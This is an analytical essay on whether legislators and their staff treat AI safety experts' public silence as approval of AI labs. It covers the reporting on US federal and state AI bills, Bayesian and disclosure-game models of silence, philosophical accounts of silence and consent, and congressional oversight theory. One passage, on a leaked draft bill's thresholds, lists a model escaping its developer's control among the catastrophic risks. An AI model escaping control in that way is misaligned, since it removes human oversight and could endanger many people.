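# Do policymakers read the AI safety community's silence as approval of AI labs?

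## The claim, and the different things silence can mean to an official

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legislatures are now deciding how closely to regulate them. By June 2026, Illinois had passed a safety bill for the most advanced models and two members of Congress had drafted a federal one, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Few of the people making these decisions have technical training. Some people who work on AI risk think that officials (elected legislators, their staff, ministers and the civil servants who shape AI policy) therefore look to experts for cues. On this view, when a lab does something and no safety expert objects in public, officials assume the experts approve. If officials do reason this way, experts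 who stay quiet are giving the labs support they never intended. The worry may be misplaced if officials aren't paying attention to the experts.

Suppose a lab publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. (Anthropic and others called the first ones, from 2023, responsible scaling policies, or RSPs.) A senator who will soon vote on a bill to write such frameworks into law asks a staffer whether this one is any good. The staffer searches the news and finds the lab's announcement and a couple of articles, but no complaint from any safety expert the staffer recognizes. According to the claim, the staffer then tells the senator that safety experts are comfortable with the framework, though none of them has said so.

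### Who the experts are

The AI safety community is the loose collection of researchers, nonprofits, funders and company staff who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It has no membership list, and nobody can speak for all of it. Some members work inside the labs, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Others are academics, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

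The nonprofits are harder to classify. On 16 September 2026 a group of organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Its signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, but also Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which a staffer is unlikely to think of as AI specialists. An official who wants to know whether "the safety experts" have objected to something must first decide whose objection would count.

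There are decent reasons to treat these people as a check on the labs. They understand the technology, most of those outside the labs don't earn their living by selling it, and they have a reputation for worrying, so a lab that satisfies them has presumably met a high standard. Members of Congress also ask for outside views. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill to gather feedback from stakeholders, experts and the public, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). They introduced a reworked version in July as the FRONTIER Act, and in a release from Obernolte, their colleague Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve it. Such thanks are routine in press releases, and they don't show that officials drew conclusions about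 people who didn't comment. Still, an open invitation to comment gives silence a little more weight, because someone had the chance to object and didn't.

Staff inside the labs are an odd check on them, since the company they would be criticising pays them. Much of the community has also long preferred private channels. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes years of closed-door discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly.

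### What the silence is about

Silence here means that experts made no public objection an official could have come across, whatever they said in private. They may be silent about a safety framework, as when a lab loosens a threshold in its policy and no expert comments. They may be silent about a model release, as when a lab releases a new model with a report on its own safety tests and nobody outside the lab disputes that the tests were enough. They may also be silent about a lab's position on a bill. For example, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other large technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

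Experts can see frameworks and releases more easily than lobbying, much of which is not public. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, wrote that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and be large enough to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

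Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". A staffer who had the draft a week earlier would probably have found no public objection to it. It would have been a bad mistake to read that silence as approval, since most of the critics had presumably not yet seen the text.

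### Six ways to read it

Even when experts have seen what a lab is doing, an official can interpret their silence in at least five ways, or not notice it at all. In the endorsement reading, the official infers that the experts approve. In the weaker no-alarm reading, the official infers only that nothing is wrong enough to need attention. The official might also conclude that the experts do not believe their own warnings, are divided, or are not free to speak. The staffer in the example would write a different memo in each case, and a researcher would need to look for different evidence to learn which of these inferences officials actually make.

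| Reading of the silence | What the staffer would write | What would show that officials reason this way |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approve (endorsement reading) | Safety experts support this framework | Officials credit experts with support that no expert has voiced |
| Nothing is alarming (no-alarm reading) | No problems reported, no need to spend time on it | Officials drop the subject when nobody complains, without attributing any view to experts |
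| Experts do not believe their own warnings | They talk of catastrophe and carry on as usual | Officials discount the experts' other warnings as well |
| Experts are divided | The field has no settled view | Officials describe a split, or count the quiet experts against the critics |
| Experts are not free to speak | Ask them in private | Officials seek confidential talks, or propose protection for whistleblowers |
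| The official never noticed | Nothing about experts | Officials cannot say who the experts are or whether they objected |

Only the endorsement reading credits the experts with a favourable judgement, but several of the other readings would help a lab just as much. A senator who thinks the experts approve will probably leave the framework alone, as will one who has heard no alarm or one who has never heard of the experts. Legislators doing nothing after experts said nothing is therefore weak evidence for the claim, because all three senators would have done the same. Better evidence would come from what officials say they believe about the experts, or from how they react when an expert objects. An official who had assumed approval should be surprised and revise that belief, while one who had merely heard no alarm should start paying attention. An official who never noticed the silence may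 well miss the objection too.

An official could plausibly conclude that experts do not mean what they say. Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone, yet he works for a company that builds it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's statement, said colleagues stay because they believe no rival will act as responsibly, so it is better to get there first. An official who does not know this reasoning may find it easier to doubt the stated risk. That would hurt the experts' standing, but it would not amount to approval of anything the lab has done.

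Experts may stay silent because they fear retaliation from their employers. Bagiński and Buteau want lab staff who privately favour a ban on artificial general intelligence to support one publicly. They also ask influential staff to press their employers to allow such statements without retaliation, and to say so publicly if the employer refuses. An official who suspects that experts are under this kind of pressure should treat their silence as very weak evidence of either approval or disapproval.

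Complete silence is rare. Nolan also reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But a general warning isn't an objection to a particular framework or bill. An official can hear many general warnings and still wonder why nobody has complained about the document under discussion, and might even find that silence more reassuring than silence from people who never complain.

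### Praise and private criticism

Explicit praise differs from silence because an official who hears an expert commend a framework doesn't have to infer approval. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe charged that quiet experts mislead politicians. Their most recent example was people who endorsed RSPs more loudly than they voiced their private belief that AI progress should stop. An official who concluded that these experts were content could have relied on their praise as well as their silence, so the example can't show the effect of silence alone.

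A statement can also mix praise and criticism. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Obernolte–Trahan draft for its bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and, in the same statement, opposed its preemption of state laws. A staffer who reads this knows where the group stands on those points but still has to interpret its silence on any other provision. The staffer may do so with more confidence than if the group had said nothing, because a group that listed its complaints might be expected to list them all.

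An expert who criticizes a lab privately can still seem silent to most officials. If the expert tells one senator's office in a meeting that the lab's framework is weak, that office has heard an objection, but the other offices in Congress have not. Criticism made inside a lab reaches no official unless someone passes it on. Bagiński and Buteau make a related point about common knowledge, which requires people to know something and also know that others know it. Experts who keep their views private make it harder to reach, they argue, even if many of those experts agree.

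### How information reaches a legislator's office

Whether a staffer interprets silence at all depends on what information normally reaches them. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a 2019 study by Harvard's Belfer Center of how Congress obtains technical information, drew on input from more than 140 people, including former members, staffers, scientists and lobbyists. It describes staffers as generalists with too much to read. One former staffer estimated that about 90% of the material an office gets is unsolicited. Offices also do not seek out most of their meetings, and an office short of time may never hear all sides of a debate. Staffers take technical questions to colleagues on the committees and to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for members. News coverage strongly influences what they work on, according to a 2018 evaluation by TechCongress, which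 places technologists in congressional offices.

Much of the information offered to officials about AI comes from companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies in 2025, 30% of all AI lobbyists. Company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by a lack of in-house expertise, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In that article, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute said legislators could use a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". Members know that their sources have interests. At a hearing of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, one speaker acknowledged that much outside information comes from people with a particular point of view, which the committee has to sort through. Officials have also begun to consult AI. In a survey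 of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, about the same share as for experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Chatbots and search engines are unlikely to turn up criticism that an expert made only in private.

This way of working seems to favour the dullest of the six readings, since an office that waits for information to arrive has no particular reason to notice that some of it hasn't. But staffers who are used to every interested party turning up might instead conclude that a party which stays away has no complaint. There is some evidence that offices form mistaken beliefs about people they hear from too little. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2022), which surveyed senior congressional staffers, found that those who relied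 more heavily on conservative and business groups for policy information had a more distorted picture of what constituents wanted. The survey was about constituents, though, and an office may think about a handful of experts quite differently.

The evidence on the claim runs from the general to the particular. It begins with probability theory and the norms of conversation, which determine when it would be sound to read silence as endorsement. Political scientists' findings on legislators who wait for complaints come next, followed by experiments and surveys on how people, including legislators, read a missing signal. The remaining sources deal with AI directly: accounts from people who brief officials, how much safety experts have objected in public and what has held others back, the references in official documents, and what officials did when experts spoke out.

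## When silence is good evidence of approval: probability, disclosure and the norms of conversation

Silence is good evidence of approval when experts would probably have spoken up if they disapproved. If an expert complains about every bad safety framework, officials have a reason to trust the ones she doesn't complain about, but they learn very little from the silence of an expert who hardly ever complains. They can use probability theory to work out how much to conclude in each case.

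### One silent expert

Suppose a lab publishes a framework that is either sound or unsound, and a single expert reads it. The expert can tell which it is, and approves if it is sound and objects if it is not. Before hearing anything, a staffer gives the framework a probability p of being sound. The speaking rate, s, is the probability that an expert who objects will say so where an official can hear it.

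A sound framework always meets with silence here. An unsound one meets with silence only if the expert keeps quiet, which happens with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a staffer who hears nothing should believe the framework is sound with probability

P(sound | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Take a staffer who starts with no idea either way, so p = 0.5. If the speaking rate is 0.8, silence should raise the staffer's confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. If the speaking rate is 0.2, silence should raise it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.56. Silence never counts against the framework in this set-up, so the staffer can reasonably treat it as mildly good news, but overestimating the speaking rate will make the staffer too confident. A staffer who thinks the rate is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 will be 83% confident when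 the silence only justifies 56%.

The starting point matters too. A more suspicious staffer, who starts at p = 0.2, should end up at 0.56 if the speaking rate is 0.8 and at 0.24 if it is 0.2. Two sensible people can therefore disagree about the framework after observing the same silence.

The speaking rate also depends on who is listening. Suppose experts voice 80% of their objections in public, but a particular staffer would come across only a quarter of those. This staffer should use a rate of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so silence justifies a confidence of 0.56 that the experts approve, not 0.83. It is easy to use 0.8 by mistake, because a staffer who knows that the experts are outspoken has no record of the objections they missed. A committee aide who follows AI policy daily can reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from the same silence.

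Experts may also object to sound frameworks, at some rate f. The probability that they stay silent about a sound framework is then 1 − f, and the formula becomes p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)). With p = 0.5, s = 0.8 and f = 0.4, silence raises the staffer's confidence to 0.75. If f equals s, experts object to sound and bad frameworks equally often, so their silence isn't evidence either way. An expert's reputation for worrying therefore doesn't make their silence evidence that a framework is sound unless they object to bad frameworks more often than sound ones.

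So far this section has assumed that an expert who doesn't object approves. But experts often have no view, perhaps because they haven't read the document. Suppose a staffer thinks an expert is equally likely to approve, object or have no view, and that objectors speak up 80% of the time. If the expert is silent, the chance that they object falls from 33% to 9%, but the chance that they approve rises only to 45%. Even if objectors always spoke up, it would rise only to 50%, because experts with no view are silent too.

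Experts who approve sometimes say so, which further weakens the endorsement reading. If approving experts would praise the framework in public half the time, silence in this example lowers the chance of approval from 33% to 29%. The no-alarm reading is much easier to justify, since it requires only that an objection has become less likely.

### Ten silent experts

An official would be right to treat a whole field's silence as stronger evidence than one expert's if the experts decide independently whether to speak. If ten reticent experts each have a speaking rate of 0.2, the chance that all of them stay quiet about an unsound framework is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Their joint silence should raise the staffer's confidence from p = 0.5 to 0.90, which is more than the silence of one outspoken expert would raise it.

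But experts who know each other and read the same things may stay quiet for the same reason. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that one shared reason keeps all ten silent whatever they think, and that otherwise each has a 0.2 chance of speaking, as before. The probability that all ten stay silent about an unsound framework is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.11), or about 0.55, and the staffer's confidence in the framework should be 0.64. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the shared reason would silence them too. Even a thousand silent experts would raise the staffer's confidence only to 0.67.

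Experts may all be silent for the same reason. The text may be secret, as Anthropic's draft federal bill was before Politico published it, or the experts may all prefer to raise concerns in private or depend on the same funders. The evidence on public objections, discussed later, bears on how common such reasons are. An official may also miss every objection for a single reason. Suppose ten experts each voice 80% of their objections, all on one website, and there is only a 0.25 chance that the staffer reads it. A staffer who hears nothing, and doesn't know whether the website ever reached the office, should be only 0.57 confident that the experts approve, even though they are numerous and outspoken.

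### Why a critic's silence differs from a company's

These calculations take the speaking rate as given, but economists have studied how people decide what to reveal when they want to influence a listener. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their product. The sellers can prove it at no cost or stay silent, but they can't lie.

If product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, at 0.5, every seller above 0.5 will disclose. The products of the sellers who stay silent then average only 0.25, so sellers above 0.25 will disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to speak, and buyers treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality. By this reasoning, if a lab could easily publish the results of a safety test and doesn't, an official should suspect that the results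 are bad.

A critic who wants the official to think less of a framework has the opposite incentive. If the official assumes that an uncriticised framework is average, the critic will publish the flaws of every framework below 0.5. The frameworks that escape criticism then average 0.75, so the critic gains by criticising those below 0.75 too. The threshold keeps rising until the critic stays silent only about a perfect framework. A critic's silence is therefore good news about a framework, although the same logic makes a company's silence bad news.

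Few critics know everything, however. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this process can stop short if a seller may have no information and can't prove it. Buyers then can't tell a seller who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. The same applies to a critic. Let k be the probability that the critic knows the framework's quality, and let t be the quality below which an informed critic speaks. A silent critic either knows nothing, in which case the expected quality is 0.5, or knows that the quality lies above t, in which case it averages (1 + t)/2. The critic should speak exactly when the truth is worse than what the official would infer from silence, so t must equal that inference:

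t = [(1 − k) × 0.5 + k(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − k) + k(1 − t)]

This simplifies to kt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = 1 / (1 + √(1 − k)). If the critic is informed half the time, silence raises the expected quality from 0.5 to 0.59, and about 71% of silences come from uninformed critics. If the critic is informed 90% of the time, silence raises it to 0.76, and about 32% of silences come from uninformed critics. Silence from a company informed equally often would lower the expected quality to 0.41 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

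Labs also control much of what critics know. If a lab withholds its test results, outside critics are less likely to be informed, so their silence is weaker evidence of approval. An official who hears nothing from either side should therefore be wary of treating the critics' silence as a substitute for the missing results, because the critics may be silent only because the lab withheld them.

Dye's model, turned round in this way, also assumes that the critic always wants to lower the official's opinion and loses nothing by speaking. Suppose instead that a fully informed critic has something to lose, and will speak only if doing so lowers the official's estimate of quality by at least 0.25. Silence then raises the expected quality to 0.75, rather than the 1 it would reach if the critic had nothing to lose. If the required drop is 0.5 or more, the critic never speaks and the official learns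 nothing. AI safety experts seem to fall short of the ideal critic in different ways. Lab employees are more likely to know about a problem but have more to lose by publicising it, while outsiders can speak more easily but often know less. Experiments described later have tested whether people reason as these models assume.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who draw conclusions from silence assume they would have heard otherwise, without calculating any probabilities. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this way of thinking in a 2010 book and in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, an article in Episteme, illustrates it with a woman in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and dismisses the rumour because the major newspapers would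 have reported it. Goldberg set out five conditions that together make such a belief reliable. The woman easily meets them, but a staffer who wonders whether any safety expert objects to a framework may not.

| Goldberg's condition | What it requires | How it applies to an expert whom the staffer never meets |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone is disposed to report such things | Some journalists and advocacy groups report expert criticism, but they may not cover every framework |
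| Reliable coverage | The source reliably uncovers and publicises them | Private objections, and opinions that nobody asked for, can easily go unreported |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to find out and report | Experts may need days or weeks to read a technical document |
| Silence | The person has come across no such report | The staffer meets this by hearing nothing |
| Receptivity | The person would have come across a report if there were one | A staffer who reads general news may miss a specialist forum |

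Reliable coverage and receptivity correspond to the 0.8 and the 0.25 in the earlier multiplication. A staffer can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) argue that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence when coverage is good. They agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that information must also spread beyond its discoverer, sometimes through a chain of sources. An expert's objection might have to pass from a blog to a reporter, then to a committee aide and then to the staffer. If each of these three steps succeeds half the time and experts publish 80% of their objections, the staffer hears one objection in ten. Silence then justifies raising the staffer's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.53.

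Goldberg adds that the belief is justified only if people are also sensitive to the social conditions that make their sources reliable on the subject. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s who lacks this sensitivity. He hears that police treat Black drivers unfairly, but rejects the claim because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, and racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him.

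A newspaper can cover sport and wars well but miss local events, so its readers would be wrong to assume that nothing happened locally just because the paper didn't report it. A staffer could make a similar mistake by expecting experts to object as reliably as industry lobbyists, who have good reason to tell an office when they dislike a bill. An expert who dislikes the same bill may have no lobbyist and may not know that the office is working on it.

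### Silence in conversation

An official might also infer approval from silence because, in ordinary conversation, people are expected to say so if they disagree. This reason doesn't depend on how well news travels. Goldberg develops the idea in a 2020 book, *Conversational Pressure*, which Klieber (2024) summarises and criticises in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*. Goldberg builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's view of conversation as a cooperative activity. On this view, a listener who silently rejects a claim is being uncooperative and risks misleading everyone else. Goldberg concludes that speakers may assume by default that a silent listener hasn't rejected what they said.

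Goldberg also defends two stronger versions. He argues that any assertion is either accepted or not, so speakers may assume that a silent listener has accepted it. Where the purpose of the conversation is to exchange reliable information, they may even assume that the listener believes it, which comes close to the endorsement reading. Klieber reports that Goldberg supports the default partly by citing proverbs in ten languages that equate silence with assent, and organisations in which a proposal passes if nobody objects.

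Suppose a lab executive tells a senator at a hearing that the company's framework would catch any dangerous model, and a safety expert at the same table has every opportunity to reply but says nothing. On Goldberg's account, the senator may presume that the expert accepts the claim. But the presumption fails if the exchange isn't really a conversation, or if the expert had a stronger reason to keep quiet. Goldberg's examples of such reasons include serious consequences for the listener and the difficulty of being heard in a huge crowd.

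An expert outside the room, by contrast, breaks no rule of conversation by staying silent, because the executive wasn't speaking to them and they may never learn what was said. The lab did publish its framework, but that doesn't make the expert's silence much better evidence of approval, since the expert is then one of thousands of possible readers, much like a member of the crowd. If the staffer later tells the senator that safety experts are comfortable, no expert is there to correct the claim.

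Organisations that treat silence as consent usually avoid this problem by setting clear rules. They know who their members are and send them the text, and the members know that if they don't object by a certain date, they will be counted as agreeing. The AI safety community has no membership list and has agreed to no such rule. An expert who ignores an open request for comments, like the one Obernolte and Trahan made on their draft bill, hasn't agreed to anything unless the request says that officials will treat silence as support.

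Klieber rejects even the general default. She argues that silence sometimes communicates disagreement even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies, so people have to interpret it case by case. She also thinks that saying nothing at all and talking while leaving something out need different treatment. Safety experts mostly do the second, publishing papers and giving interviews without mentioning a particular framework. Klieber understands Goldberg's principle to concern a listener who is literally silent.

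### When experts have a duty to object

Another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, thinks Goldberg's account assumes that conversation is more cooperative than it really is. In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), she gives ordinary reasons why people who disagree say nothing. They save their objections for the issues that matter most, because others stop listening to people who always complain. They may lack the power to object safely, or come from a culture that discourages objecting. Often they are just tired or busy. Silence also has many functions in communication, some of which contradict each other.

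Listeners usually can't tell why someone is silent. Lackey admits that she hardly knows when members of her own family are preoccupied, so she doubts that anyone can generally infer acceptance from silence. A staffer who has never met a safety expert knows even less about why that expert is silent. If five experts ignore a new framework, one might be on holiday and another might be saving a complaint for a more important bill, and the staffer could find out only by asking.

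Goldberg can reply that these are exceptions to the default. *Silence Misinterpreted*, a chapter that defends the default even under oppression, also uses it to explain part of the harm of silencing people. It argues that if listeners weren't entitled to take silence as acceptance, it would be harder to see why someone who is afraid to object is also wronged by seeming to agree. Lackey answers that exceptions should be unusual, and these reasons are present in almost every conversation. The dispute may matter less to an official than it seems, because both philosophers would tell a staffer who has good reason to think an expert is afraid to speak not to count that expert as a supporter.

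An official could still argue that experts have a special duty to object. A doctor who hears a dangerous claim about vaccines has more reason to correct it than most people do. Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, agrees that expertise and authority strengthen the duty, because an expert's objection is more likely to change minds. But she compares the duty to charity, where people must give something but have considerable freedom to choose when and to whom. A safety expert who has objected to several bad policies this year may have done enough to let another one pass.

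The duty is stricter when only one person is in a position to help. In one of Lackey's examples, a scientist hears a colleague praise a cancer treatment that the scientist has already found ineffective and often harmful. The scientist must speak up about that treatment immediately. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an outside evaluator who has tested a model and found that the lab's public account is wrong. If the evaluator was free to publish the finding, an official could learn more from the evaluator's silence than from the silence of a commentator who had only read the account.

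The duty also weakens when other people object, since another objection may add little. This gives experts a reason to wait for someone else to speak, which could make a large group's silence less informative than one person's. Suppose a lone expert would voice 80% of objections, but each of ten experts expects the others to speak and so voices only 8%. Even if the ten decide independently, their joint silence raises a staffer's probability that they approve from 0.5 to only 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the lone expert.

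An expert who objects to one thing can seem to accept another. Lackey imagines two witnesses who know that neither of two suspects committed a murder. If one witness clears the first suspect and says nothing about the second, the police may reasonably conclude that the second is guilty. Similarly, an advocacy group that criticises only a bill's preemption of state laws risks seeming to accept the bill's other provisions. It could prevent this misunderstanding by saying that it hasn't assessed the rest of the bill.

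### Freedom to speak

The political philosopher Philip Pettit is more willing than Lackey to treat silence as evidence of approval, but only where people are protected if they speak. *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (Pettit 2018), which restates an argument he first made in 1994, distinguishes speech that nobody happens to obstruct from speech that laws and norms protect. Pettit argues that only protection "enfranchises" silence. If everyone knows that people can safely object, then someone who doesn't object is presumably content with what the authorities propose. Without protection, silence may just as well signal fear, and the powerful can interpret it however they like. His extreme examples include North Korea and Nazi Germany, where rulers could present the silence of terrified people as agreement.

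A safety researcher in a democracy is in a very different position, but the distinction is still useful. If a lab's managers tolerate public criticism from their staff but could change their minds tomorrow, the staff's speech is unhindered but, on Pettit's account, not protected. Their silence therefore remains ambiguous even if no manager has ever punished anyone. A professor whose university guarantees academic freedom comes closer to meeting Pettit's condition. An official who wanted to apply it would have to find out what protects each expert, because "the AI safety community" includes people in both positions.

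Pettit's condition removes fear as an explanation for silence, but even a protected expert may not have been paying attention, and a professor who has never opened a framework may have nothing to say about it. Goldberg agrees that silence can justify inferring assent but finds Pettit's view too strong. According to Klieber, Goldberg doubts that anyone can say exactly when the conditions of free speech hold. He also denies that silence is itself a way of saying something, because a silent person usually doesn't intend others to recognise a message in it.

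### Speaking for the silent

Officials and companies may have their own reasons to prefer one interpretation of silence. Politicians sometimes claim to represent people who have said nothing, as Richard Nixon did when he appealed to a "silent majority" against anti-war protesters. The political theorist Mónica Brito Vieira argues in *Representing Silence in Politics* (2020) that such claims are hard to disprove, because nobody can check what the silent think and the speaker can portray objectors as an unreasonable minority. She considers it deeply problematic to infer authorisation from a lack of objection, since people need some power in order to object.

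Safety experts have far more access to public debate than most of the people she has in mind, but her warning about claims that can't be disproved still applies to them. A lab could say that most experts are satisfied with its framework and that the few who complain are activists. It could then dismiss each new objector as another activist and keep counting everyone who hadn't spoken as a supporter.

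Under probability theory, if silence raises an official's confidence in a framework, an objection must lower it. An official who would dismiss any objection therefore should not be reassured when none arrives. In the first example above, the staffer had a 60% chance of hearing nothing, which would raise their confidence to 0.83, and a 40% chance of hearing an objection, which would lower it to zero. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.5, the confidence the staffer started with.

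Brito Vieira also distinguishes silence that people choose as a form of action from silence that results from neglect or an inability to speak. Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, wins seats in the British parliament and refuses to take them, and nobody mistakes its absence for approval of British rule. An expert might similarly refuse to comment on a company's framework because they think only governments should set safety standards. A staffer who didn't know the expert's reason couldn't tell the refusal from contentment.

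Whether anyone notices a silence depends on what they expected to hear. Brito Vieira makes this point in a later book, *Democracy and the Politics of Silence*, where she writes that members of an audience can disagree about whether there was a silence at all. An official who never expected safety experts to comment on a bill won't notice that they didn't. Officials will therefore read silence as endorsement only if they know enough about the experts to expect an objection, but not enough to realise why one might be missing.

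### Evidence without a message

Someone could object that this gives the distant expert's silence too much weight. On this view, Bengio, in Montreal, communicates nothing to a senator's office by not writing about a framework, because he and the office were never in a conversation about it. A staffer who finds approval in his silence is making it up.

The objection holds for communication, but people also learn from things that nobody meant to communicate. Grice himself distinguished the way words mean something from the way smoke means fire. If a staffer knows that an expert reads every new framework and publicly criticises most of the bad ones, the staffer can learn something from a month without criticism, even if the expert has never heard of them. The formula depends only on whether the silence would have been less likely if the expert had objections.

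On Goldberg's account, the senator at the hearing could presume that the silent expert accepted a claim until some reason for doubt appeared. The staffer reading the news at a desk isn't in a conversation with the expert, and so needs some reason to think that an expert who disagreed would have objected and that the objection would have reached the office. The expert is also less clearly responsible if the staffer is mistaken. An expert who lets a false claim pass at the hearing has arguably misled the senator. Leahy and Gabe bring that charge against quiet experts in general, but it is harder to make when the expert didn't know that anyone was drawing conclusions.

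A staffer can often resolve this difficulty by emailing an expert the framework and asking for any objections by Friday, which creates something close to the missing conversation. If the expert replies "I haven't read it", the staffer would know that the earlier silence wasn't endorsement. No reply would still be ambiguous, but the staffer would at least know that the expert had been asked.

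## Legislators who wait for complaints: what political science predicts

Few offices have time to email an expert about every new document. Many legislators instead rely on outsiders to tell them when something is wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that this is sensible, in response to critics who thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies.

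### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for outside parties to complain. Congress still has to make complaining practical, for example by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, letting them challenge agencies in court and helping them organise.

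The argument, as Magazinnik presents it in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, assumes that Congress can choose either kind of oversight, that agencies act on Congress's behalf, and that members want to be re-elected and so seek credit and avoid blame. Members on patrol have to search for problems themselves and may spend weeks on decisions no constituent cares about, while those who wait for an alarm leave the searching to interest groups and step in only where somebody will be grateful. Members should therefore prefer alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that responding to an alarm wins headlines, while routine oversight brings little political reward.

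Complaints come from people hurt by an agency's decisions. If nobody complains, the legislator leaves the agency alone and works on something else. McCubbins and Schwartz also argued that Congress often states its goals so vaguely that members can't tell whether an agency has violated them until someone objects. A complaint then helps define the problem, and without one the legislator sees nothing to fix.

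A senator who waits for complaints and hears none about a lab's safety framework will conclude that it doesn't need attention, and has no reason to wonder what safety experts think of it. This is the no-alarm reading. The endorsement reading requires the senator to also infer that the experts approve, and the theory gives a busy legislator no motive to do that. A motive might appear later, if a reporter asks why the senator did nothing and "the experts were fine with it" is a convenient answer.

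The theory fits AI labs imperfectly because labs, unlike agencies, don't work for Congress. Someone who objects to a federal regulation can usually comment on the draft and may be able to sue over the final version. A safety expert who suspects that a lab's tests were poor usually can't demand the results or sue the lab. Legislators who are used to hearing about every unpopular regulation may therefore expect complaints about labs that nobody is able to make.

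### When a legislator can learn from an informant

Outsiders may also mislead the legislators who rely on them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) note in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that a legislator can learn what an agency is doing by monitoring it directly, asking the agency, or asking a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes time away from other work, and the agency and the third party may have reasons to hide or distort the truth. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) identify four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant. Any one of them may be enough, but if all four are missing, informants can't protect the legislator from a bad proposal.

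The informant in their model always speaks, telling the legislator that a proposal is either better or worse than the existing policy. The model applies to a quiet expert only if we assume that the official takes silence to mean "this is fine". The conditions then add much more credibility to complaints than to silence.

Informants reveal how much they care when they visibly give something up to act. If making a proposal costs $100, a legislator can infer that making it is worth at least $100 to whoever does so. Officials could draw a similar inference when Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and warned about AI companies. But silence is less informative when speaking up would require a large sacrifice, as it was for the critic who had something to lose.

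Suppose an informant knows whether a proposal is X or Y and would pay a $10 penalty for lying about it. The informant receives $19 if the legislator accepts X, $24 if the legislator accepts Y, and $11 if the legislator rejects the proposal. Falsely recommending X would gain the informant $8, less than the $10 penalty, but falsely recommending Y would gain $13, more than the penalty. A legislator who hears a recommendation can therefore rule out a harmful X, though not a harmful Y.

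Legislative offices may shut out lobbyists they catch in a falsehood. A safety expert could similarly lose credibility by raising a false alarm, but probably not by failing to mention a real problem, since it is hard to prove that the expert knew about it. This risk may keep experts who are unsure from speaking.

A legislator can trust an informant who shares their goals, but should learn nothing from what an informant says if their goals are certain to differ. Safety experts and legislators presumably want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may weigh that risk differently against economic growth or competition with China. A senator whose main concern is child safety can't infer much from a bioweapons expert's silence, because a bill could deal well with bioweapons and badly with child safety.

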